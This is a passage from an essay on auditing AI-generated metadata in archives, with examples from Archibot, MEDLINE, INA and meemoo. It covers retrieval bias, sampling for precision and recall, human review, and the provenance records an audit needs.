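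In real archives, the gap may close faster than in this model if staff deliberately describe neglected material, or it may widen if producers prefer clips they have already seen in other programmes. In *The Audiovisual Archive in an Era of Disinformation and Misinformation* (Pietsch, 2024), Willemien Sanders, a media scholar who works with the Dutch broadcast archive, describes how reusing familiar images affects the public. She says programme-makers can fix a group in a single role when they constantly reuse one kind of image of it.

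Sanders also gives an example of a researcher breaking the loop. Some people in the Netherlands still think of residents with Moroccan or Turkish backgrounds as passive and poorly integrated. The researcher searched the archive with a question in mind and found many overlooked recordings, from the years when these groups first arrived, that showed them as active members of Dutch society.

### Answers from eight passages

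A chat interface can narrow the selection of documents further than a page of search results does. In October 2024 the European Parliament launched Archibot, which uses Anthropic's language model Claude to answer questions about the Parliament's archives. According to Euronews (2024), Archibot made over two million official documents dating back to 1952 searchable in several languages, whereas the archives had previously been available only in French.

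In *Future-proofing archives in the digital age*, Delépine (2025), who heads the Parliament's archives, describes how the system works. Once archivists have processed the records of a particular body or person, the system cuts each document into overlapping passages of about 300 tokens, the words and word fragments that language models work with, and computes an embedding for each passage. When someone asks a question, it merges the ten best results from a keyword search with the twenty best from an embedding search and scores them again for relevance. It keeps up to eight results that score more than 40 per cent of the top score. Claude then writes an answer from these results.

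An answer therefore rests on roughly 2,400 tokens, or fewer than 2,000 words, from an archive of millions of documents. Eight passages may be plenty for a question with a single factual answer, but too few for a question about a dispute. Suppose 40 passages are relevant to a debate from 1965, and five of them state the view of a small party. If the model received eight of the 40 at random, there would be a 31 per cent chance that none came from the small party. Someone who read 20 search results, also drawn at random from the 40, would miss the party only about 2 per cent of the time. The real system ranks passages by relevance, so the true figures could be better or worse, but any system that keeps so few passages will often leave out a minority view.

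A page of search results usually shows that there are more, but a paragraph looks complete, so the reader may not realise that anything is missing. The European Parliament tells users that they can "chat directly with the Archive's documents", which does not suggest that software first chooses eight passages. Archibot cites its sources, so a careful reader can check what the answer includes, but finding what it leaves out requires a separate search.

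Delépine argues that because the answers draw on archival sources, the system avoids the invented statements that language models are known for. *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025), by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, disputes this. The campaign group obtained the Parliament's test documents, which contain thirty questions in French, and reports that Claude gave a wrong answer about the first president of the European Commission. The Parliament had described Archibot as a tool for researchers, archivists and historians. The group found that the Parliament opened it to everyone without assessing its use by the general public, who are likely to treat an answer on the Parliament's website as authoritative. The test used models that are now out of date. Newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but they would still write from the passages they received.

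The gain in access is still large. People used to need specialist knowledge, language skills and often an in-person visit to use these records, according to FIAT/IFTA's *Changing Sceneries, Changing Roles Part XII* (2026). Someone can now ask in Maltese about a document that exists only in French. Other institutions are following. *From Valparaíso to Latin America*, by Carmona Aguirre and Sanchez Rivera, reports that Chile's Chamber of Deputies took inspiration from Archibot, and NARA lists a chat interface to its own records among its planned pilots.

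### Other sources, editors and forgotten footage

People learn about the past from their families, schools, films and the internet as well as from archives, so a defender of premise 5 can argue that these other sources dilute any bias in one archive's search. In the factory example, uneven tagging reduced union reports from 50 to 43.75 per cent of the results. If a producer finds 60 per cent of her clips by searching and gets the rest from sources that treat both sides equally, union officials will make up 46.25 per cent of her clips. If viewers then take half of what they know about the dispute from her programme and half from other balanced sources, the union share rises to about 48 per cent, which reduces the original gap of about six points to less than two.

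This is a good argument when an event is well documented, but it depends on the other sources being balanced and independent, and for broadcast history they may be neither. INA is the legal repository for French radio and television, so documentary-makers, news sites and teachers who want old French footage often depend on the same catalogue. If they all search it, the same imbalance in search results reaches the public through documentaries, news and lessons. If only one regional station covered a local strike, there may be no other footage to correct the impression.

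Editors also choose what to publish. At INA, archivists attend the morning news conference with the journalists. Antoine Bayet, the institute's editorial director, told Pietsch that they discuss at length whether and how to reuse a disturbing clip. In 2019 INA's archivists found an excerpt from a 1990 literary talk show in which the writer Gabriel Matzneff spoke of his preference for sex with minors. Only one other guest, Denise Bombardier, challenged him. The clip entered the French debate about sexual violence as evidence of what television audiences had once accepted, although nobody can say how many opinions it changed.

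But editors can choose only from what they or their archivists find, and subject descriptions have become more important to that search at INA. Its website used to feature footage tied to anniversaries, which archivists can find by date. Since 2016 INA has looked for footage related to the day's news, often publishing within a few hours. That leaves archivists little time to browse, so they rely on the catalogue, their memory and their colleagues. Memory and colleagues favour people and programmes that are already well known, as with Matzneff, a famous author on a famous programme.

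The defender's best reply is that AI also brings forgotten footage back. BBC Motion Gallery expects AI-assisted search to reveal recordings whose original metadata does not reflect their value to today's producers, and ITN's channels can show film that it broadcast once or never, Fry reports. Much of this material would otherwise have stayed in Assmann's storeroom. This is a strong reason to use AI in archives, but it can't also support premise 5, because it depends on better descriptions changing which footage reaches the public. Reuters plans to digitise a further 12,000 hours of ITN's archive, enrich the search metadata with AI, and license the footage to its customers from 2027. Newsrooms around the world will then choose from the footage that those descriptions allow them to find.

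## What an audit has to measure

Newsrooms that buy footage through an archive's search page cannot tell which clips are missing from the results because of how they were described. The archive's staff can find out, but not through the simplest test, which is to check a sample of the software's proposed tags and count how many are right.

In *Sometimes the apple does fall far from the tree*, Wilson (2025) checked a single tag in MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of medical research, which has used software to tag articles in all its journals since April 2022. Of the 1,705 records that software alone had tagged *Malus*, the genus of apple trees, 135 (7.9 per cent) had nothing to do with apples. Eighty of these used "apple" in a figure of speech, such as "bad apples", and 23 mentioned the company Apple.

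Wilson sampled only records that had the tag, so the error rate of 8 per cent, which may well be tolerable, doesn't count any study of orchards that lacked it. Wilson also describes an editorial, "Tackling Metastasis", which the software tagged "Football" and "Athletic Performance" without adding any tag for cancer, so anyone checking the cancer tags would miss it.

A fuller audit measures five things:

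1. **Errors:** the share of assigned tags that are wrong
2. **Misses:** the relevant items that should have had a tag and did not get it
3. **Gaps:** how much errors and misses differ between groups of people and between periods
4. **Change in retrievability:** which items become easier or harder to find when the same searches run with and without the AI metadata
5. **Exposure:** which items the archive's pages actually show to users

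Staff can measure errors, misses and gaps by checking samples of items. To measure the other two, they have to run or record searches, because a correct tag may not change any search results, or may push a better item off the results page.

### Errors among assigned tags

To estimate how many assigned tags are wrong, staff draw tagged items at random and compare each tag with the original recording or document, not with a machine transcript.

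A good result is stronger evidence when the sample is larger. Eighty-two of Wilson's records came from a newer system that the National Library of Medicine introduced in April 2024, and the tag was right in all of them. If the newer system had been wrong 5 per cent of the time, roughly the older one's recent rate, the chance of getting all 82 right would have been less than 2 per cent. The newer system is therefore very probably better, though its true error rate could still be as high as 4 per cent.

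Staff also need more than a right-or-wrong mark, because a vague value can count as accurate, as it did in the 4-H test. Wise and colleagues mention a 56-page document that received only a two-sentence description. An audit could mark each tag as wrong, right but too broad, or right and specific, and report the share of each.

### Items the software missed

Missing tags are harder to count, because checkers have to decide which tags an item should have before they can notice that any are missing. Amar-Zifkin, Ekmekjian and colleagues (2025) handled this well in *Algorithmic indexing in MEDLINE frequently overlooks important concepts*. They drew a random sample of records that software had tagged in February and March 2023. Two librarians independently read each record's title and abstract and wrote down the main concepts before looking at the software's tags. A checker who sees a plausible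 list of tags first will probably check whether those tags are right and forget to ask what else belongs there.

Of the 711 records assessed, 334 (47 per cent) had at least one fault, and 307 (43 per cent) lacked any tag for an important concept. A study of flu vaccination after heart problems had no tag for cardiovascular disease. An article that abbreviated "chronic urticaria", a skin condition, as CU was tagged "Copper". In 2024 the library replaced the system that produced these tags. The assessment had no human-tagged records for comparison, so it does not show whether people would have missed fewer concepts.

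An archive also has to write down when a record deserves a tag. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* explains that MEDLINE's software gives an article the 8 to 20 terms it ranks as most important, which may not include every term that applies. A medical reviewer who wants every trial of a certain kind needs all of them to be tagged. A news bulletin that mentions a strike in one sentence deserves the "strike" tag under one rule but not under another, so the number of missed tags depends on the rule as well as the software.

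Suppose an archive's software gives the tag "labour disputes" to 2,000 of its 100,000 news segments. Staff check 200 of the tagged segments and 1,000 of the untagged ones.

| | Segments | Checked | Deserved the tag | Estimated total deserving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 2,000 | 200 | 170 | 1,700 |
| Untagged | 98,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 980 |

Of the 200 tagged segments checked, 170 were tagged correctly, so precision is 85 per cent. The software correctly tagged about 1,700 segments and missed about 980, so recall is about 63 per cent. It made about 1,280 mistakes in 100,000 segments, so its overall accuracy is about 98.7 per cent. Software that never assigned the tag would be about 97.3 per cent accurate, which makes overall accuracy close to useless for a rare topic.

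The estimate of 980 is based on ten segments, and a different random sample might easily have contained six or 15. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of untagged segments that should have the tag runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, so recall could be anywhere from about 49 to 78 per cent. This range assumes precision is exactly 85 per cent, but allowing for uncertainty in precision would move the central estimate of recall by less than two percentage points.

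A very small sample can be worse than none. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that a small sample may contain no missed items, which makes recall look perfect. If staff in this example had checked only 100 untagged segments, they would have had a 37 per cent chance of finding no misses.

Quadrupling the sample roughly halves the uncertainty. If staff checked 4,000 untagged segments and found 40 that deserved the tag, recall would lie between about 56 and 71 per cent. At two minutes a segment, the check would take 133 hours, compared with 33 for 1,000 segments.

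Staff can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by checking a larger share of the segments where misses are likely. They might set aside 8,000 untagged segments whose transcripts contain a word such as "walkout", or whose confidence scores fell just below the threshold. Suppose they check 400 of these and find 40 misses, then check 1,600 of the other 90,000 and find three. Each miss in the first group represents 20 missed segments and each miss in the second about 56, which gives an estimate of about 970 missed segments. Recall then lies between roughly 55 and 70 per cent. These 2,000 checks are about as precise as 4,000 random ones. Staff still need to sample the other 90,000 segments, because these include reports that the software misheard or gave a very low score.

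Even so, an archive with 500 subject tags would need about a million checks to repeat the exercise for each one. Sampling whole items, as Amar-Zifkin and colleagues did, tests every tag at once but gives only a rough figure for any single tag. An archive could sample items across the whole collection and use the more detailed method only for the few topics where a gap would matter most.

### Gaps between groups and periods

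Wilson found an overall error rate of 7.9 per cent, but the rate differed greatly between periods. Among records of articles published from 2020 to 2024, 6 per cent were wrong (94 of 1,475). Among those published from 2015 to 2019, more than half were wrong (35 of 63). Wilson thinks the older records had probably come from special batches, such as comments and backlogs. Someone researching 2015 to 2019 would have encountered a much higher error rate than the overall figure.

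An audit can miss differences between groups in the same way. *Filtering failure* (Askin, Ostapyk and Epp, 2025) cites a test of an earlier version of MEDLINE's software on patent texts. For the tag "Female", precision was 93 per cent and recall 65 per cent. A check of only the assigned tags would have found few errors, although the software had missed about a third of the texts that should have had the tag.

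Measuring such gaps takes more checking than measuring an average. In the earlier factory example, recall was 90 per cent for company reports and 70 per cent for union reports. An audit needs about 60 relevant items from each side to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,000 from each. In the labour disputes example, where fewer than three segments in 100 deserved the tag, staff would have to check about 4,500 random segments to find 120 relevant ones. Most archives would have to start from items they already know to be relevant, such as those with staff-written abstracts. This is much quicker, but it leaves out whatever nobody described before.

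Measuring a gap is also not enough to identify its cause. Suppose the software correctly tags 90 per cent of reports recorded in a studio and 60 per cent of those recorded outdoors, regardless of who is speaking. If 80 per cent of the company reports come from studios but only 20 per cent of the union reports do, overall recall will be 84 per cent for company reports and 66 per cent for union reports. Within each setting, recall is the same for both groups. Statisticians call the setting a confounder because it is related to both the group and the result. The remedy here would be better speech recognition for noisy recordings. But whatever the cause, people searching the archive would see too few union reports, so an audit should give both the raw gap and the gap adjusted for setting.

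*Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (Singh, Bhatia and Joshi, 2026) applies this reasoning to museums. If a museum collected mostly textiles by women and oil paintings by men, a model that ranks oil paintings higher would seem biased against women even if it ignored the artist's gender. The researchers took 1,500 records from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and inferred the artists' genders, mostly from first names. They used two versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, to compare each picture with three pairs of phrases. One pair was "an important masterpiece of fine art" and "a minor, forgettable work of art". A picture's score was the probability of the flattering phrase minus that of the dismissive one, averaged over the three pairs.

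Singh and colleagues found no significant gap between the scores of works by men and works by women. With one version of CLIP, the 534 works by men scored −0.0035 on average and the 209 works by women −0.0067, on a scale from −1 to 1. Chance could easily have produced this difference, and the other version gave a similar result. Gender still made no significant difference after they adjusted for the medium, the century and the picture's proportions. All these factors together explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in scores. The study therefore supports the advice to look for confounding but does not provide an example of it. Singh and colleagues conclude that their phrases were too blunt to detect bias, and do not claim to have shown that the model is fair.

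The records that Singh and colleagues left out of their audit may matter more than the ones they included. They could not assign a gender for 618 of the 1,500 records, and about 70 per cent of these were textiles, ceramics or woodwork. They excluded another 139 for lack of a usable image. Three-quarters of the remaining 743 works were paintings. They point out that women's domestic work often entered museums without the maker's name, so their audit mainly covered artists the museum had already recognised. Not all of the 618 were anonymous, because the method also set aside unisex names, Latinised names and many non-Western ones. An archive that audited only the segments with named speakers would have much the same problem.

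Archives also need to run such tests on their own material. Gavali and colleagues describe a test of a version of CLIP, modified to reduce bias, on photographs from colonial contexts. The modified model found pictures of women less accurately than the unmodified one, and a search for a white person returned no white people. The standard fairness tests use present-day photographs, so a model can pass them and still fail on an archive's collection.

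### Software that flags biased wording

A description can be accurate and still demean someone or leave them out. No archive has the staff to reread millions of records for such problems, so some use software. *Don't Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches for 687 contentious terms in five languages and has processed more than 7.9 million records. About a quarter of the terms are ambiguous, so the tool uses context to classify each use of them as contentious or not. It adds an explanation and leaves the original wording in place.

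A list of terms cannot catch bias that involves no offensive word. In *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, Havens, Terras and colleagues (2025) tried to detect this kind of bias with classifiers, programs that learn from examples how to sort text. They trained them on 11,888 descriptions from the University of Edinburgh's archive catalogue, in which five people had marked stereotypes and omissions. One description identified the people in a group portrait as Laurencin, Apollinaire, Picasso and "his mistress".

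The basic classifier flagged stereotypes with 94 per cent precision and 75 per cent recall, and omissions with 86 per cent precision and 54 per cent recall. Its flags were usually right, but it missed nearly half of the omissions. A flag counted as right if it matched the combined marks of the five people, who often disagreed, with an average agreement of 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Each person marked on average only about two-thirds of what the combined set contained, so a single reviewer would also miss a good deal.

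Havens and colleagues then showed the results to ten archivists, librarians and curators at the university. The participants thought the classifiers could help them choose which collections to review first, notice habits in their own writing, and support requests for more staff, but they did not want software to rewrite anything. Several objected to treating gendered words as faults, because a title such as "Mrs" is sometimes the only clue to who a woman was. One also asked why the scheme behind the classifiers did not count "housekeeping" as an occupation. The scheme recognised only job titles, and so repeated an old way of overlooking women's work.

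The classifiers flagged an unusually large number of descriptions in one collection of photographic slides. One participant suspected a fault in the data, while another thought the reason was that the captions dated from the height of the British Empire. Someone would have to read the captions to settle this. Software like this can help an archive decide what to read first, but a description it doesn't flag may still be biased. Archives would also have to test it again on AI summaries, which differ from the descriptions it learned from.

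### The same searches with and without AI fields

The most direct way to measure a change in retrievability is to run the same searches on two versions of the index:

1. Freeze a copy of the catalogue, so that nothing changes during the test. After Askin and colleagues ran their search, they noticed that 14 records had switched from software-only to human-reviewed tagging.
2. Build one index from the full copy and another without the transcripts, summaries and tags that AI produced. If AI text replaced staff descriptions, restore those first. Otherwise the second index will be emptier than the old catalogue was, and the AI will look better than it is.
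3. Draw several thousand queries at random from the search log, remove personal details, and give common queries more weight.
4. Run every query on both indexes with the same ranking formula and settings, and save the first ten results.
5. For each query, list the items that appear in both sets of results, the items that enter with the AI fields, and the items that drop out.
6. Ask staff to judge whether a sample of the entering and dropping items is relevant, without telling them which index each item came from.
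7. Add up the results for each item, group and period.

An audit's sample should include rare queries. *Optical character recognition quality affects perceived usefulness of historical newspaper clippings* (2022) cites research on digitised newspapers showing that errors in machine-read text hurt searches most when both documents and queries are short. Research on the French national library's newspapers found a higher risk for uncommon words that contain frequently misread letters. A test limited to popular queries would probably miss some of these effects.

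For the factory example, suppose that 1,000 logged queries about industrial disputes fill 10,000 places on results pages.

| Places in the top ten | Company reports | Union reports |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI fields | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Dropped out | 1,800 | 2,200 |
| Entered | 2,425 | 1,575 |
| With AI fields | 5,625 | 4,375 |

The balance shifted by only 625 places, but 4,000 places went to different reports. An archive that compared only the totals would miss most of the change. The table cannot show whether the change was an improvement, so staff have to judge relevance. If most of the 2,200 union reports that dropped out were not about industrial disputes, users lost little. If they were relevant and the company reports that replaced them were no better, the AI fields did harm.

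Askin and colleagues came close to such a test with real searches. Medical reviewers often use a filter that removes records tagged "animals" but not "humans", to avoid reading about animal experiments. Askin and colleagues ran a standard search for clinical trials published in 2021 and 2022, then read the records that the filter removed to find studies of people.

| Who assigned the tags | Records removed by the filter | Human clinical trials among them | Share |
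|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 4,865 | 67 | 1.38% |
| Software, then a person | 3,062 | 7 | 0.23% |
| People alone | 2,517 | 5 | 0.20% |

The share of trials wrongly removed was nearly seven times as high for software as for people. The software had mistagged 205 human studies of all kinds. In 32 of them, the abstract mentioned earlier work on animals, which apparently misled the program. Having a person review the software's tags removed most of the difference.

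The three groups contained different articles, so some of the difference may come from what the articles were about. The percentages are shares of the records the filter removed, not of all human trials, so they do not show how likely the filter was to remove a trial. Tagging the same records both ways, as the with-and-without test does, would avoid the first problem.

Duplicate images in some collections offer a small natural experiment on how descriptions affect search. Gavali and colleagues found one colonial photograph under three identifiers. One copy had a caption naming the village and the activity, while the other two had only the general label of a lecture series. Because the picture is the same, any difference in how often a keyword search returns each copy must come from the descriptions.

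### What users are shown

A test that checks only the first ten results doesn't account for the different ways people search. The wrong animal tags distorted results only when somebody applied the filter, so comparing unfiltered results would have missed the problem. Visitors to an archive also sort by date, tick subject boxes, follow recommendations and give up after three results on a small screen.

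To measure exposure, an archive has to record which items its pages displayed, in what position and with which filters, and count the displays for each item and group. Counting only openings is not enough, because people can't open an item that the page never displayed. If union reports get 44 per cent of both displays and openings, for example, visitors open them as readily as company reports, so any shortage arises before the visitor chooses.

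Audits of other interfaces need different data. Visitors to *The American Story* pick three topics out of 65, which gives 43,680 possible combinations before they choose the types of record they prefer. Auditors could simulate visits for a random sample of these combinations and see which of the two million records never appear. For a chat interface such as Archibot, they would need both the answers and the passages that the system passed to the language model.

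The same index can also serve some people much better than others. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* describes how medical reviewers cope with unreliable tags. They run very broad searches, retrieve thousands of articles, and have at least two people screen them to find perhaps a few dozen worth reading in full. A family looking for a grandfather's speech will not do that, so an archive whose heaviest users are professional researchers should analyse casual visitors separately. Otherwise, its average will understate how much those visitors miss.

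### Baselines, group labels and missing searches

Each of these measurements needs a baseline, and no baseline is neutral. Suppose that union reports made up 30 per cent of results under the old catalogue and make up 44 per cent with the AI fields, but account for half of the relevant reports in the archive. Their share of results has risen by 14 points but is still six points below their share of the holdings. The holdings are not neutral either, because archives have gaps of their own. The professionals in the Edinburgh workshop regarded bias as unavoidable, as did Bowker and Star. An audit can still be useful if it states which baseline it used and why, and it is more convincing if it uses two.

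Group labels can also be disputed. One workshop participant had catalogued the papers of a person who called themselves a "Highland traveller". A present-day member of the community asked the archive to replace this with "Gypsy Roma Traveller", because many now find the older term derogatory. Auditors comparing how easily people can find this community's records would have to decide which items belong to it and what name to use. In a manual check, Singh and colleagues' program got the genders of 96 of 100 artists right, but 18 of 20 for artists of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. It had only two genders to choose from. Colonial collections rarely have reliable group labels, according to Gavali and colleagues, and using software to guess people's ethnicity from their faces would create sensitive data that archives have good reason to avoid.

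Archives can avoid some of these disputes by grouping items by roles that the recording makes clear, such as union official or company spokesperson. Where they do need labels for people, they can report "unknown" as a separate group, which would have kept the museum's textiles visible. They can also check whether the result holds under more than one set of labels.

Search logs have a gap that is harder to fill, because they contain only the searches that people made. Someone who looked for Punjabi-language programmes twice in 2019 and found nothing has probably stopped searching, and so leaves almost no trace in a 2026 log. Logs also reflect what the old catalogue could do. If its entries gave little more than a channel and a date, regular users will have learned to type channels and dates. Replaying those queries on an index of new transcripts would show little change, and the archive might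 wrongly conclude that the AI made hardly any difference, good or bad.

An archive can repeat the test some months after new search tools open, when people have started to search for different things. It can also add queries from outside the log, such as questions sent to the enquiry desk, Google searches that led people to the site, and requests from community groups that rarely use the archive. The Dutch newspaper study found that invented queries are a poor substitute for real ones, but asking people what they would look for if they expected to find it gets closer to the searches they gave up on.

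## Who checks, and what records a check needs

Many archives already have staff review machine-made tags before publishing them, so they may see little need for an audit. Premise 4 of the low-risk argument, that people can see and correct errors because the original remains, depends on this review. AFDAS (2025), which funds training in the French media, found that most uses of AI in audiovisual companies still included a systematic human check before publication. In a few cases, including automated indexing, the tools performed well enough for companies to consider dropping the check.

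### What staff catch when they review tags

A review screen typically shows an item beside the tags software proposes for it, but doesn't prompt the reviewer to add missing ones. The librarians who tested MEDLINE's tags avoided this problem by making their own list of concepts first, but that takes much longer than approving proposed tags.

An archive can narrow the review further by setting a confidence threshold, automatically publishing tags that score above it and sending staff only the rest. Suppose software proposes 10,000 tags, of which 8,000 score above the threshold. If 4 per cent of the high-scoring tags and 30 per cent of the other 2,000 are wrong, there are 320 errors that nobody looks at and 600 that staff have a chance to catch. Even if reviewers catch two-thirds of the 600, 520 of the 920 wrong tags still reach the catalogue. The scores can also mislead. Magnus and colleagues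 report that meemoo cannot judge the quality of a transcript from the speech engine's confidence scores alone.

People also tend to accept what a machine suggests. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", and participants had to decide whether it was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Participants caught 82 per cent of the spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of the figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught 31 per cent of the errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counts as an emission.

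Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer wrong figures, but also fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not fall. A cataloguer who can approve a heading with one click, but has to search a long list to replace it, faces the same temptation to approve a wrong one. An archive could let reviewers flag a heading with one click and have someone else find the replacement.

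Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Among the 1,230 people who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with more favourable views of AI accepted more wrong figures. Attitudes weren't randomly assigned, so this shows only a correlation, but it still suggests that an archive shouldn't leave all the checking to the colleague who pushed for the software.

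Subject tags involve more judgement than emissions figures. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label quotations from community conversations in the United States. The main experiment used 200 quotations from conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each quotation, choosing from 20 themes, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. When people worked unaided, their labels included 40 per cent of those that the language model GPT-4 had chosen. When other people saw the model's suggestions first, the figure was 81 to 87 per cent, even where the screen said that the suggestions came from AI. The suggestions made people more confident but did not save them time.

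The suggestions also changed what a researcher would find. People working unaided gave the label "Basing decisions on data" to four quotations, while people who saw the suggestions gave it to 19. Either number could be wrong, since people often disagreed about these themes and the model may have drawn attention to some labels that fit. But the reviewed labels were no longer independent human judgements.

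An audit needs a sample tagged by people who do not see the machine's tags until they have finished. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. The model scored 0.47 against labels that people chose unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both cases. An archive that treats machine-suggested tags as correct because staff approved them will therefore overrate its software.

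Both experiments used paid online workers, and specialists can do better. Davis, Mundt and Nellis (2026) report on a pilot in which American University in Washington used a tool called JSTOR Seeklight to describe protest posters. Experienced staff accepted 174 of 180 titles and 152 of 180 descriptions without changes, but only 20 of the 180 sets of subject headings and five of the 180 name fields. Many of the headings needed only a change of format. Others looked correct but broke the Library of Congress's rules on when to use them, the kind of error that most of Beck's participants missed. Staff also added missing details, such as the names of Richard Nixon, Hubert Humphrey and Henry Kissinger in a cartoon of three men plotting over a map.

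These reviewers knew the material, and a senior colleague read the records after them. Few archives could do the same for 100,000 items. But the pilot suggests that an archive with similar results could have staff read every name and only a sample of the titles.

Review is also easier when the source is short and the reviewer has all of it. At RTS, the French-language Swiss broadcaster, documentalists use a language model to draft headlines and summaries of news agency items from their scripts, according to FIAT/IFTA's seminar programme. A reviewer who has the script can notice a missing story. Faces are harder to check. FIAT/IFTA's *Awards 2019* (2019) describes how RTS documentalists built a database of 5,500 public figures. Matches go into the archive's management system, where they help with indexing and users can search them. The documentalists therefore exercise much of their control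 earlier, when they choose whom the software can name.

The person in a recording is often its best reviewer, because she remembers what she said and will probably notice if a paragraph is missing. FIAT/IFTA's book of the Cardiff seminar contains seven chapters that AI helped to edit from transcripts of talks. Each speaker approved the text before publication, a chance that most people in a news archive never get.

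### The records an audit depends on

Suppose a user reports that a bulletin about Ljungby has the tag "Lundby". Staff can correct that tag by listening to the bulletin. But to find out whether the software made the same mistake in 200 other bulletins, they need records that someone had to start keeping before it ran.

| Record | What to keep | What staff can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tag provenance | The model or person behind each tag, the date and the confidence score | Find other tags from a faulty source |
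| Model and prompt versions | The exact version, settings, threshold and full text of the prompt | Repeat a run, or explain why two batches differ |
| Earlier values | Every tag that someone changed or deleted, with the date and reason | Count errors and undo bad corrections |
| Vocabulary version | The edition of the term list or knowledge base in use that day | Distinguish a wrong tag from an outdated one |
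| Processing log | Every item the software handled, including those that received no tags | Distinguish "found nothing" from "never ran" |
| Query log | Searches, filters and the results displayed, without users' identities | Measure what the tags changed in search results |

Archives can easily lose these records in the course of ordinary work. Seeklight does not store prompts, so staff have to save them elsewhere. In the American University pilot, staff applied one description to a whole batch of Peace Corps photographs, and "community development" became one of the headings for a picture of men eating watermelon. Someone who finds that heading in ten years will understand why it is there only if the batch description survives.

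Corrections can also destroy evidence. McCarthy's *AI powered metadata workflows at ICAEW* explains that archivists at the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales review machine-made metadata and occasionally delete whole fields. This is good practice for the catalogue, but a deleted field is also one of the clearest signs of where a model fails. If the system keeps no copy, the archive loses that evidence and has only the published records, which look fine.

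Vocabularies can change during a project. In early 2024, two librarians in North Carolina asked students about the Library of Congress heading "Racially mixed people", and the Library replaced it with "Multiracial people" that June. An auditor who didn't know the date of the change might count every older tag as a mistake.

Query logs need more protection than the other records, because people search for relatives, illnesses and their own names. An archive can remove account names, network addresses and exact times, and link the searches from one visit with a random number that it never reuses. Rare queries are still a problem because an audit needs them, but a family's surname and village may identify the person who typed them. The archive could keep rare queries in-house for a fixed period, compare the search results, and then delete the text and keep only the counts. Outside researchers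 could receive the common queries, or send the archive a program to run and get back totals.

Older catalogues often have no place for the records a check needs. At Sweden's national library, Toftgård and Rende were working with an inflexible system and did not want to invest heavily in a solution that new technology would soon overtake. A note recording only that AI wrote a summary would not let staff tell one model's work from its successor's. But the records can be kept outside the catalogue. A table with one row per run, linked to the items by their identifiers, would be enough to start with.

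### meemoo's log and a change of model

meemoo records which AI engine generated which metadata and when. It keeps the results in a separate store, where partners can inspect them before importing any into their own systems, and it plans to mark imported tags as machine-made. The shared reference set of public figures has a log of its own, modelled on Wikidata's, which records who changed which entry.

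The two logs are most useful together. If the software labels a cyclist with his twin brother's name, the tag's record gives the engine and the date. Staff can then use the log of the reference set to see who added pictures to the brother's entry before that date, and whether one of them shows the wrong twin. If so, an archivist removes it, and the next overnight run compares the corrected entry with every partner's videos. Organisations can also register as stakeholders for a person, so meemoo would know whom to warn.

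The engine and date alone do not identify the threshold in force or the reference picture that produced the match, so an archive that copied this design should record both. The correction also has to reach partners who have already imported the wrong name. meemoo has planned a project on how to handle corrections to automatically generated data.

The log becomes more important when an archive changes models. Meemoo would have to recompute all the lists of numbers that represent faces, because lists from different models can't be compared. Computing them the first time, together with face detection, took about ten weeks. Confidence scores from different models aren't directly comparable either, because a score of 0.9 may mean something different in each.

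Staff can learn little about what a new model has changed from the total number of tags. In the earlier example, an archive's software gave the tag "labour disputes" to 2,000 news segments, about 1,700 of them correctly, and missed about 980. Suppose a new model gives it to 2,300 segments, of which 1,600 had the tag before. The total has risen by 300, but 400 segments have lost the tag and 700 have gained it. Staff check 100 of each and find that 60 of the losses were mistakes and 80 of the gains were correct. The archive has therefore gained about 560 correct tags and lost about 240. Recall has improved from about 63 to 75 per cent, but researchers can no longer use the tag to find those 240 or so reports.

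An archive that kept the old tags can restore them to those 240 reports and look for anything the reports have in common. If it overwrote the tags, nobody will know which reports were affected. A historian who counts reports about strikes by year also needs to know when the software changed, or she may mistake its effect on the count for a change in industrial unrest.

When a collection is tagged again, the new run should not replace a name that a cataloguer typed in after listening to the tape. But if the system also protects every tag that a person only approved, it will keep the old model's errors that reviewers missed. The provenance record should therefore show whether a person wrote, changed or only approved each tag.

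### Choosing an auditor

An archive's own staff are the obvious people to check its AI-generated metadata, since they can open restricted recordings, read the logs and recognise oddities. When INA used AI to map ten years of French broadcast news, the team checked the output by hand against the archive and interviewed experts. JournalismAI's *Mapping 10 years of French broadcast news* reports that some increases in a topic's coverage happened because a channel had specialised staff, not because of events. An outsider with only the data could easily have misread those increases. But staff who chose the software, or who announced how many hours it had processed, have reasons to prefer a good result. Asking a colleague from another department to draw the sample and write the report would help a little.

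A shared body can run checks that small archives can't. Before it bought speech recognition, meemoo transcribed 240 minutes of its partners' recordings by hand, including street interviews, theatre and dialects, and compared the competing systems on them. It could use the same recordings to test each new version. The European Broadcasting Union runs a private "AI Sandbox" where broadcasters can try tools on their own material. A body such as meemoo also supplies the tags, so it would be auditing its own work, though two such bodies could audit each other.

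Outside researchers are more independent, and much of the evidence on retrievability and colonial photographs exists because libraries gave them access. But they choose questions they can publish, and few will come back every year to check the same catalogue. Joint work between archive staff and outside researchers can keep some of the advantages of both. *Audiovisual Heritage and Its Uses at the Swiss Public Broadcaster* (Weber, Comte and Vallotton, 2023) brings together an RTS archivist and two media historians to discuss how each side uses the archive.

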